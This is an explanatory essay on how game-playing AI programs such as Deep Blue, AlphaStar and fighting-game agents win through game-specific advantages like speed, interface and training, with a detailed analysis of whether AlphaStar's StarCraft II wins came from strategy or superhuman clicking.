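# How AI systems win games without general intelligence

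## What does it mean to win a game without general intelligence?

Game-playing programs are among the oldest projects in artificial intelligence (AI). Games suit research because the rules are explicit, the score is usually clear, and strong human players provide a standard to beat. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and in 2019 a program from OpenAI beat OG, the world champion team at the video game Dota 2. Other programs have beaten leading players on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and at poker.

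Deep Blue could not have played Go, and AlphaGo could not have played Dota 2. Their victories demonstrate game-specific skill, which is how well a system plays one game under fixed rules and conditions, regardless of how it acquired that skill. General intelligence is the ability to become good at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, from limited experience. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a formal measure on this idea. A player can have either one without much of the other. Someone who learns a new card game in an evening and loses every hand has shown some general intelligence but hardly any game-specific skill.

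A program may play well because it reacts faster than a person, receives more information, calculates further ahead or has practised more. Any feature of a player or contest that improves the player's results is a source of advantage. A win that depends on these advantages still counts, but how much we can infer from it about other tasks depends on which advantages produced it.

### From performance to competence

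People constantly judge ability at one task from performance at another. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the example of a visitor to a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions, gets a confident and sensible answer, and concludes that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus. Likewise, we would expect anyone who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee to know whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Brooks objects that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it has the competence that a human performer would have.

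Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, acknowledged that dozens of chess programs that ran on laptops outranked every human who had ever played, but argued that their competence at chess was nowhere near the human level. Such a program could not explain why one move was better than another, except that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options. It also could not teach chess, except by serving as a practice opponent.

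People have learned a good deal from game programs, so the point about teaching needs some qualification. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, played certain opening rolls differently from the experts of the time, and its choice is now standard. But human analysts had to notice the difference and work out what it meant, which is roughly what Brooks had in mind.

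Changing a game slightly separates skill at that game from general intelligence more clearly. Brooks argued in 2017 that a small rule change does not throw off a human player but would have thrown off AlphaGo or Deep Blue. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) point out that we would expect the world's best Go player to cope with a different board size, lose on purpose if asked, and play at least passable chess, but that few of these expectations hold for most game-playing programs.

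Some of Brooks's examples are out of date. The image labellers of 2017 could only label images, but current language models that accept pictures easily answer the Frisbee questions. The gap between performance and competence therefore varies between systems and can shrink. Brooks still finds it wide in robotics, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) he points out that humanoid robots that dance and somersault have practised each stunt for the exact floor and walls in the demonstration, while a four-year-old can wander through a house they have never seen before.

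Inferring general intelligence from skill at a game is much safer with people than with programs. Nearly every adult who can play chess can also hold a conversation, follow the rules of a new game and find the way home. People who score above average on one test of mental ability also tend to score above average on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks this pattern among the best-established findings in psychology, though researchers still dispute what the common factor behind it is. The pattern is only a tendency, and *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, notes that individual test items often show low, zero or even negative correlations. A chess champion may well be ordinary at mental arithmetic, but will still have the basic abilities that a program built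 for one game may lack.

Experiments confirm that people overextend the inference, though not quite as Brooks described. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Workers who received no feedback still expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for a human partner.

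Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after every set, and they too expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to rise and fall together far more than a person's, although the real correlations were similar. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It doesn't fit Brooks's account, in which people simply apply their model of a human being to the machine, because they would then have expected the same unevenness from both partners. The study covers only trivia, and its participants were not AI experts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

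Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people treat an AI's success on a task that is hard for humans, or its failure on one that is easy for humans, as strong evidence about its overall performance. Games like chess and Go are especially likely to make people overestimate an AI because people find these games hard. People can also underestimate a system that fails at an easy task but is excellent at others.

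The problem persists as systems become broader. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people predicting whether a language model would answer one question correctly, before and after seeing its answer to another. They then modelled what happens when people give a system the questions they believe it can answer. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse, because short interactions had left people overconfident about them. A model that handles arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus would mislead people in this way, since hardly anyone would think to test it on single-variable calculus.

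Press coverage of game matches offers cruder examples. Canaan and colleagues cite a 1997 *Weekly Standard* article that dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game against Kasparov as mere calculation, then credited it with brilliance and creativity for winning the second. Another article described AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, as "smart and self-aware".

### How the programs learn and choose moves

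Most of the strong programs since the 1990s get their skill from a mix of learning and calculation. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. In a game the natural reward is winning, but it comes only at the end, after dozens or hundreds of moves, so it is hard to tell which moves helped.

TD-Gammon shows one solution. It used a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to estimate from each position how the game would end. The training procedure compared the estimates for successive positions and adjusted the network to reduce the difference between them. It compared the last estimate with the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. The program's last version lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion,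 by a single point.

TD-Gammon practiced through self-play, in which a system improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage and as many games as the computers can run, but it limits the system's experience to situations that the copies create. The researcher Mike Cook warned in 2018 that OpenAI's Dota 2 program could therefore be vulnerable to tactics it had never met in self-play.

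Search means working through possible future moves before choosing one, and the obstacle is the number of possibilities. Canaan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 300 available moves per turn in Go, which gives 90,000 sequences after two turns and 27 million after three. A game lasts around 200 turns, so a program has to discard most sequences early and judge unfinished positions without playing them out. Deep Blue did this with rules crafted by human experts. AlphaGo used neural networks trained on professional games and self-play. By the same estimate, the video game StarCraft has about 10^50 options at each step, which makes exhaustive search impossible.

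### Seven dimensions of fairness

A contest seems unfair when circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Canaan and colleagues offer the example of a chess match in which the players' starting pieces depend on how much weight they can lift. Nobody objects when strength decides a weightlifting competition, so what counts as unfair depends on the game. For matches between people and machines, they distinguish seven dimensions:

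- Input: whether both sides receive the same information. OpenAI's Dota 2 program received the health and attack value of every unit in its sight at once, where a human has to click on the units one by one.
- Output: whether both can act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision. The Dota 2 program could simply specify an ability and a target, while its opponents had to combine key presses with imprecise mouse movements.
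- Experience: whether both have spent the same time on the game. A program can play itself day and night on many computers, and a professional gets through a few serious games a day.
- Knowledge: whether both can draw on what others have compiled. Deep Blue used a database of openings and endgames during play, a kind of help that most human competitions forbid.
- Compute: whether both have the same computational power. Search lets a program try out continuations exactly, rather as if a human player had brought spare boards and pieces to the table.
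- Psychology: whether emotion and fatigue affect both. After losing to AlphaGo, the Go champion Ke Jie called psychological factors possibly "the weakest part of human beings".
- Common sense: whether both know the same things about the world outside the game. A person who has never played a particular video game will guess that coins are worth collecting and that a cracked wall may give way to a bomb.

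Input and output make up most of a player's interface, which is how it receives information about the game and sends its moves. They matter far more in video games than in board games. AlphaGo needed a human assistant to enter Lee Sedol's moves and place its own stones, but a camera and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player.

Canaan and colleagues observe that contests between humans mainly regulate these two dimensions. Sports have weight classes and disability divisions, and they ban certain drugs. Differences in the other dimensions usually count as part of a player's skill. Spectators praise a grandmaster for knowing more openings, calculating further ahead or staying calm, yet the same qualities in a machine can look like cheating. This double standard has some basis, because a person's deep calculation comes from a mind that does many other things and can reasonably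 be admired as a sign of wider ability, whereas Deep Blue's came from hardware built for chess.

Six of the dimensions can favour the machine, but Canaan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that common sense tended heavily to favour humans. That judgement fits programs that begin training with no knowledge of anything outside one game, but it fits language models less well because they learn a great deal about coins, walls and dragons from text. The imbalances do not all favour the same side, which is one reason Canaan and colleagues doubt that any contest between a human and a machine can be completely fair.

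### Measuring an advantage

Comparing sources of advantage requires a common unit, and game researchers often use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which the expected score between two players can be calculated. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a fixed table that the formula closely approximates. The table gives .76 for any gap from 198 to 206 points. A player can score 76% over 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins and 48 draws.

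The formula can also convert scores to rating gaps, which is useful because percentages understate differences near the extremes. If a program scores 90% against a fixed opponent and 60% after its makers switch off one component, its lead drops from about 382 points to about 70, a loss of about 311. A fall from 60% to 30% is just as large in percentage terms but lowers the rating by only about 218 points. Ratings are relative to a pool of players, so a rating from games among computer programs is not on the same scale as a FIDE rating, and neither measures anything beyond the game in question.

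An ablation is an experiment that removes or weakens one component of a system and measures how much performance changes. When removing an advantage makes no sense, the experimenter can equalise it instead, for example by giving the machine a human reaction delay, or by making it move a camera around the map, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft II program AlphaStar. In either case, a large drop in performance means that the win depended heavily on that advantage under those conditions.

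The drop in performance after removing a component can misstate how much that component contributed. A program with both fast reactions and a full view of the map might play almost as well after losing one of them but far worse after losing both, so the separate drops need not add up to the combined drop. A program trained with a component may also play worse without it than a program that never relied on it, in which case the drop overstates the component's value.

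Removing a computer's advantages stops being informative if taken too far. Every technique a computer uses follows instructions, and Canaan and colleagues warn that a critic who discounted everything that looked like mere calculation could never credit a machine with mastering a game. Even a program that kept winning after every reasonable handicap would have shown only strong skill at that game. To show anything more general, it would have to do well at games it had not trained on.

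## Did AlphaStar win at StarCraft II through strategy or speed?

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game in which both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a base and a dozen workers. The workers mine resources, which pay for buildings, research and an army. A player who has no buildings left loses. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is planning. A game lasts roughly ten minutes.

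StarCraft II players divide the game's skills into macro (running the economy and deciding what to build) and micro (controlling individual units). Good micro can let a smaller army beat a larger one, but it requires many commands in a short time, and people can only give them so fast. They see the map through a movable window called the camera and give commands with a mouse and keyboard.

Choi (2020) argues in *AlphaStar*, a master's thesis from inside the project, that changing how a player interacts with a game distorts the game. Without a time limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and at a microsecond per move it becomes mostly a contest in writing efficient code. By the same reasoning, a StarCraft player with unlimited speed plays a different game from the professionals, even under the same rules.

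### Ten wins and a loss

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. A neural network first learned to imitate human players from recordings of their games. Copies of it then played each other in a league for 14 days, improving by reinforcement learning while new variants kept joining. Some of them played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II.

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 in separate private matches. Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, specialised in Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. All ten games took place on one map, and the players faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they had little chance to learn an opponent's habits.

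Unlike the human players, AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the whole map, with no camera to move, and it sent commands as exact coordinates and unit identifiers, so it could not misclick. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results that January, nevertheless credited the wins to better decisions, not to faster clicking, quicker reactions or the interface. The argument relied on averages. AlphaStar made 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Its reaction delay, the time between an event in the game and its response, averaged 350 milliseconds.

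On the day of the announcement, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version that had to move a camera. MaNa won.

Many viewers rejected DeepMind's account of the earlier games. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a forum post about an essay by one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, put AlphaStar's bursts at more than 1,000 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds at a time and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's average was so high because he used rapid-fire keys. It added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM, which excludes commands that change nothing, were sometimes higher than those of both human players.

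### What the players did at their fastest

DeepMind released game recordings that list every command. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used them to check what each side was doing at its busiest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615.

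MaNa hit that peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either an order. Korzekwa could only guess that he was warming up his fingers. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base while keeping the units close together, concentrated its fire on the most vulnerable enemies, and used a special ability to lift others off the ground and disable them. It also gave a few orders to keep production going at its own base.

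Pointless commands can inflate a player's average actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa, who says he is not a good player, averaged 130 APM against the built-in opponent when he added pointless commands, compared with 50 in a normal game the same day, and did about equally well in both. Averages also barely reflect short bursts of speed at the moments that matter most. If a player fights at 500 APM instead of 300 for ten seconds of a ten-minute game, that adds 33 commands to the fight, possibly enough to decide it, but raises the average by only about 3 APM.

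Peak rates of actions per minute (APM) can be misleading. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then a top player, averaged 600 APM. About a third of those commands came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers, which takes a few hundred milliseconds and requires no aiming.

Korzekwa compared only the peaks that players reached in combat, measured in actions per minute (APM) over five seconds. In 15 games between professionals, most of these peaks fell between about 200 and 350 APM. A few were higher, but they seemed to include redundant clicks or orders to buildings, and Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM of real combat commands. One professional won a game in which the highest combat peak Korzekwa found was 215 APM.

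AlphaStar's speed peaked at just under 500 actions per minute (APM) or higher in every win over MaNa. It averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 APM for over five seconds on six, all with perfect accuracy. These figures are compatible with Pietikäinen's larger ones because Korzekwa was looking for the lowest peak with which AlphaStar had won.

Korzekwa lists most of the method's weaknesses. He was not an expert on the game and judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and the software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. The professionals were not a random sample either, but they came from a list of players whom fans considered exceptionally fast, so any bias should have made the human figures too high. I don't trust the exact numbers, but the errors would have to be very large to eliminate the gap.

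### Speed was not enough by itself

Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won because it was faster, though none of this proves it. Korzekwa also considers the question harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics acknowledged.

Earlier StarCraft programs are the best evidence that speed alone doesn't explain AlphaStar's wins. Most performed thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute, far more than AlphaStar, but according to DeepMind none came close to professional level. AlphaStar must have done something else much better, such as managing an economy, building a sensible army or judging when to fight.

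AlphaStar's strategy is harder to judge because experts disagreed about it. AlphaStar built more workers than a base can normally use. DeepMind presented this as a way to gain economic strength, while a match report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, listed it among decisions that professionals would question. If the extra workers were a mistake, AlphaStar won despite part of its strategy.

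The two explanations also overlap, because a player's speed affects which strategies are good. The fourth game against MaNa ended in a large battle, which AlphaStar's stalkers won against MaNa's immortals. Stalkers are mobile soldiers that shoot from a distance, and they normally lose to immortals, which are heavily armoured machines. Building so many stalkers would usually be a poor choice for a human, but it may be an excellent one for a player that can control each stalker separately. So it would be equally fair to credit the win to good strategy or to fast control.

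### AlphaStar under tighter limits

DeepMind then built a version with stricter limits and entered it in the game's public online competition, Battle.net. The results appeared in *Nature*, where Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described the new conditions, which TLO had helped to set:

- Actions: at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.
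- Latency: about 110 milliseconds between receiving an observation and carrying out the resulting action.
- Gaps between observations: 370 milliseconds on average, and sometimes several seconds. AlphaStar decided in advance when it would next look at the game, so it could be late to notice a surprise.
- Camera: a movable view, outside which AlphaStar received less information about enemy units and could not do certain things, such as place buildings.

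If something happened just after an observation, AlphaStar would typically take nearly half a second to react, because most of the 370 milliseconds would pass before its next observation and another 110 before it acted.

The action limit is looser than it looks. DeepMind explained in its October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that one of AlphaStar's actions could combine choosing units, an ability and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The limit is 264 actions a minute by AlphaStar's count, but up to 792 by the game's. In principle, AlphaStar could still have fought faster than the professionals in Korzekwa's sample, although camera movements also counted toward the limit.

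In practice, AlphaStar seems to have played at a more human pace. Playing Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for human players. It exceeded 503 only 0.1% of the time, while human players exceeded 739 equally often. Vinyals and colleagues cite these lower peaks as evidence of fairness, but the human peaks have the problem Korzekwa identified. The fastest human Zerg player reached 4,166 effective actions per minute, or almost 70 a second, which must mostly reflect held-down keys.

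Recordings of online games provide a better check. By September 2019, players had shared dozens from games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. In those Korzekwa looked at, the suspected AlphaStar's APM peaked at 380, and the peaks did not occur in combat. TLO found the new version's control excellent and precise but no longer superhuman, though his expert opinion is not independent because he was on the AlphaStar team.

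AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map. People can do this only by assigning groups of units to keys, which is less flexible. AlphaStar also received the game as data instead of pictures. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this data included things people have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy and units hidden behind others.

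AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Of its final 30 games with each race, it won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which games were against AlphaStar.

This is much stronger evidence of strategic skill than the ten wins in December, but this version of AlphaStar was a weaker player. Its best rating was 6,275, as Protoss. TLO's recent games put him at about 6,336, and by Blizzard's rating formula, AlphaStar would have won about 46% of games against a player at that level. DeepMind had estimated the version that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, but that estimate came from an internal league and the later ratings came from games against people, so the difference does not measure how much the limits weakened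 AlphaStar. Still, nobody has shown that AlphaStar can consistently beat players of MaNa's standard at a human pace.

### What happens with fewer or more actions

In one of several ablations, Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar under seven action limits and rated each version in 11,000 games against a set of other AlphaStar agents.

| Action limit, compared with the normal one | Elo rating |
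|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% (22 actions in five seconds) | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

AlphaStar lost 395 points when it was limited to a tenth of its normal number of actions. But with half the normal number, or 11 actions in five seconds, it lost only 4 points and was practically as strong as the normal version. Halving the limit should have been a serious handicap if AlphaStar's skill had consisted mainly of rapid clicking.

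Removing the limit altogether also made AlphaStar worse, by 148 Elo points. (The variant of the Elo formula used for AlphaStar gives the stronger version an expected score of roughly 60% at this gap, compared with 70% on the standard formula.) Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster versions may have spent their training refining micro instead of learning varied strategies. The critics similarly worried that a program with superhuman control of its units gains less from learning the rest of the game.

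The results don't show that speed is a disadvantage in StarCraft, because a version with no limit could always choose to act slowly. Its loss must come from what it learned, not from the extra freedom. All the versions trained for the same fairly short time, on one map and with one race, and longer training might have reversed the result. The opponents were also other programs, so the table doesn't show how a half-speed AlphaStar would do against people.

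The camera also weakened AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues tested versions that had only imitated human games, without the later league training. These versions beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one. That is a difference of about 220 points under the standard Elo formula, although a result against such a weak opponent may not carry over to professionals.

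Human examples had a much larger effect than any of these. Without any human data, AlphaStar's rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Imitation alone raised it to 936, and the full use of human data, which included rewards for following human build orders, raised it to 1,540. On Battle.net, a version trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of players. A good part of AlphaStar's strategy was therefore human strategy that its training refined and recombined.

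### Why did MaNa win in January?

MaNa's single win over the camera version can't prove that AlphaStar's earlier wins depended on seeing the whole map, though some viewers took it that way. A program that beat MaNa 80% of the time would still lose one game in five. Even the 5–0 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins five in a row about one time in 20.

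The camera is still a plausible part of the explanation. Korzekwa noticed that the version with a camera seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. It had to use actions to look around and remember what was happening elsewhere. However, DeepMind reported that this version was rated above 7,000 in its internal league, almost as strong as the version without a camera.

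Korzekwa also blames short training. The camera version had trained for only seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their league games against the ones that later beat MaNa. I find this argument weaker than it first appears, because the camera version trained against a league that was already strong, while the early agents trained as the league was still developing. The same number of days need not produce the same level of skill. If DeepMind's internal rating is even roughly right, the camera version was much better than the agents that played TLO.

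AlphaStar may have had flaws that a good player could find and exploit. MaNa kept harassing its base with a warp prism, a flying transport that drops soldiers behind the enemy's lines, and AlphaStar never found an effective response. Viewers discussing the broadcast live in a thread started by the writer gwern also remarked on a group of AlphaStar's units that passed by without doing anything. Machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár had a "gut feeling" that the camera was not the fundamental reason for the loss, according to a collection of reactions by Packt Hub.

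Later games support this reading. In the online recordings that Korzekwa studied, the player suspected of being AlphaStar trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with failing tactics. Strong human players almost never do these things. More training and more practice with the camera had evidently not removed all of AlphaStar's weaknesses. In a comment that accompanied DeepMind's October results, MaNa praised the new limits but added, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

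Korzekwa suspected the camera and the short training mattered most. Given the later evidence, I would put more weight on the flaws, and I suspect the camera made them easier to exploit. Warp prism attacks work by forcing the defender to attend to two places at once, which is difficult with a camera. The earlier agents may have had the same weakness without MaNa discovering it, since he played each of them only once. The Battle.net results can't rule this out for the final version either because, as Vinyals and colleagues note, anonymous games do not directly measure how well a player holds up against opponents who can study it over repeated games.

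### Is fast control a form of fast thinking?

Some experienced players reject the argument about clicking because they think human play is limited by how fast people decide, not by how fast their hands move. MaNa's 615 APM of key-flicking shows that a professional can press buttons faster than AlphaStar did in the same game. Professionals slow down in combat because every command requires a decision about which unit is in danger, where it should go and what to shoot next. With years of practice, players go from needing seconds for these decisions to making them almost instantly. If AlphaStar makes them faster still, it has more of the skill that separates professionals from amateurs, just as deciding quickly is part of the skill in speed chess.

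I think this is partly right. Korzekwa's figures do not separate decision time from action time, and some of AlphaStar's advantage must have been quicker decisions. But switching between two keys requires no aim, whereas ordering one wounded soldier out of a crowd requires finding it and clicking it accurately. AlphaStar skipped that step because it specified the unit directly. Professionals therefore slow from 600 APM outside combat to 300 in it partly because they have to think and partly because they have to aim, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

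The decisions involved in controlling units quickly are fairly simple. Basic programs with no strategic sense have for years controlled dozens of units individually in ways no human can match. Making many small decisions quickly is a real ability, but it is different from planning several minutes ahead or working out why an attack keeps failing. AlphaStar looked weakest at those strategic decisions.

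Another reply to the critics is that speed is useful outside games. Vinyals and colleagues mention that self-driving cars and robots must also make decisions in real time, and nobody would want to slow a car's braking to human reaction times to make it fair. How a machine does a job may not matter to someone who just wants it done, but it matters a great deal to someone using a game to judge what else the machine can do. Korzekwa writes that we already know computers can do things faster than we can, so the more interesting question is whether they can make better decisions.

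The Battle.net results are the best evidence on whether AlphaStar won through strategy or speed. They show that it could outplay nearly all human players without obviously superhuman control. DeepMind originally claimed that speed and the interface did not explain the wins over TLO and MaNa, but that remains unproven, and Korzekwa's analysis makes it doubtful. A direct test would have been to limit the December version to about 350 actions per minute in combat, retrain it under that limit, and have it play MaNa again over a long series.

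## What happens when machines are given human reaction times and interfaces?

AlphaStar's final version had limits on its actions, its view of the map, and its reaction time, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of reaction time alone. Fighting games are better for studying that effect because each player controls one character, both characters are normally in view, and most attacks take well under a second.

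### How delay changes a game

Many video games draw 60 images, or frames, per second, so each frame lasts about 16.7 milliseconds. Suppose Ann reacts in 2 frames (33 ms), Ben reacts in 12 (200 ms), and each faces an attack that lands 7 frames after it becomes visible. Ann can wait until she sees the attack and block it with 5 frames to spare, but Ben's block would come 5 frames too late. He can still guess that the attack is coming or stay out of its range.

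A reaction delay takes away some of a player's options but leaves others almost untouched. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) gives the timings for Footsies, a very simple fighting game. Its four attacks take 2, 3, 4 and 11 frames before they can hit, so a player with a 12-frame delay cannot block any of them on sight. However, an attacker who misses with one of the two strongest attacks is exposed for 29 or 47 frames, which gives even a slow player time to hit back.

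Delay also affects what a program learns. McDonald and colleagues trained programs through self-play with delays of 0 and 12 frames and kept everything else the same. The programs without a delay did better against an opponent that pressed buttons at random but very badly against one that stood still, which the programs with a 12-frame delay beat almost every time. Waiting for the other player to attack works well with perfect reactions, and the programs without a delay apparently never learned to attack first. These opponents are far too weak to measure skill, but AlphaStar similarly became weaker when it trained without an action limit.

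### Smash Bros. at 33 and 200 milliseconds

*Super Smash Bros. Melee* is a 2001 fighting game, still played in professional tournaments, in which players try to knock each other off a stage. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a program by self-play for two weeks and took it to two professional tournaments. The program had a reaction delay of 33 ms. It read both characters' positions, speeds and current moves from the game's memory rather than from the screen.

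The program beat all ten ranked professionals whose results the paper lists, with 65 knockouts to their 36 in total. The highest-ranked, S2J, was 16th in the world and lost 4–2. But the program could play only one character, Captain Falcon, and only on one stage. One player also found that crouching at the edge of the stage made the program stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side.

Firoiu and colleagues acknowledged that the program's reaction speed was unrealistic, but pointed out that Captain Falcon is poorly suited to exploiting it because his attacks take around 15 frames to become dangerous. This is only half convincing, since the human players used Captain Falcon too. Their equally slow attacks gave the program about 13 frames to respond, while a person with a 200 ms delay would have had about 3.

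Versions of the program trained with longer delays remained fairly strong at 2 or 4 frames but were much worse at around 6 to 10. The researchers suspected that the handicap during play only partly explained the decline, since delay also makes learning harder by lengthening the gap between an action and its reward. The decline can therefore make the program's earlier wins seem more dependent on speed than they were.

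*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) studied the effect of human reaction times by placing each of the program's commands in a queue to delay it. Standard training methods did badly under these conditions. On six Atari games, with delays from 0 to 333 ms, scores fell as the delay grew in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed. Longer delays also hurt performance in Smash Bros. against the game's built-in opponent.

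A delayed program has to choose each command for a situation that does not exist yet. By the time the command takes effect, its character may be in the air, stunned or halfway through an attack. The commands already in the queue partly determine what will happen, but there are too many combinations to learn separately. The 2017 program had 54 commands available, so a queue of six could be filled in 54^6, or about 25 billion, ways.

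People face a similar problem, and experiments on visual illusions suggest that the brain deals with it by perceiving moving objects slightly ahead of where they were last seen. The 2018 program similarly used a second neural network to predict the next state of the game from the current state and the first command in the queue, then repeated the process for each remaining command. It chose its new command for the final predicted state.

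Firoiu and colleagues tested three versions against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world:

| Reaction delay | Prediction | Days of training | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames (200 ms) | No | 7 | 0–6 |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | Yes | 3 | 3–5 |
| 14 frames (233 ms) | Yes | 10 | 2–5 |

Prediction seems to have recovered some of the performance lost to the delay, even with less training. There were few games, though. If the two versions with a 12-frame delay had been equally good, all three wins would still have gone to the one with prediction about 15% of the time. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which programs trained against each other and the one with full prediction won by a wide margin.

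So some of the loss under delay came from a poor training method. But neither version with prediction won more games than it lost, while the 2017 program had been ahead of every professional on its list. The programs differed in other ways, so we can't use this comparison to measure how much speed mattered. The delayed programs could also still issue commands at a superhuman rate of one every two frames, or 1,800 a minute.

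Newer Smash Bros. programs are much stronger, but the best do not necessarily play at human speed. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs, one small and one large, that learned from about 840,000 human games and then from reinforcement learning. Both play all 26 characters with no added delay, because they were built to be as strong as possible. The small program won 240 of 244 games against 14 versions of an earlier system, Slippi-AI, when both sides used characters that Slippi-AI had been built to play. The Slippi-AI versions had delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 ms), and Janati and colleagues have not measured how much this difference in delay helped Faynt.

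Other results in the same paper suggest that faster reactions were not decisive. The small program won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI that had no delay either. The large program, also with instant reactions, lost 10 of 12 games to a Slippi-AI specialist with a 21-frame delay, so reacting a third of a second sooner did not make up for weaker play. However, these were games between programs, so they don't show how Faynt would do at human speed against professionals.

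### Wins that survived a human delay

The clearest wins over professionals at human speed in a fighting game come from Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game with one-on-one duels. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their programs an average delay of 230 ms, which they report as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides used the same type of character with the same skills. However, the programs received the state of the game as data, including exact distances and the time until each skill was available again.

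Oh and colleagues trained programs with three fighting styles by changing their rewards. The aggressive program lost points for every moment the fight continued and for keeping its distance. The defensive one had no such penalties and gave more weight to its own health than to its opponent's. The third was in between. Against five professionals, including two former world champions, the programs achieved these results:

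- Aggressive: 11 wins and 1 loss
- Balanced: 5 wins and 7 losses
- Defensive: 5 wins and 5 losses

All three programs had the same delay, so reaction time can't explain why one did so much better than the others. In an interview after the first matches, the testers said that human players often need breaks between fights, and the aggressive program never allowed any. The games between programs support this explanation. Each of the three played 1,000 games against a program trained in a simpler way, which could not tire. The aggressive program won the fewest, 59.5%, compared with 63.8% for the balanced one and 63.2% for the defensive one. Much of the aggressive program's success against people therefore probably came from what Canaan and colleagues call the psychological dimension of fairness, although 12 games are too few to be sure.

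Programs with delayed reactions also beat people at Quake III Arena, a first-person shooting game set in a maze. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, trained programs to play a version in which teams try to capture each other's flag. When they delayed the programs' reactions by 267 ms, strong human players won only 21% of games.

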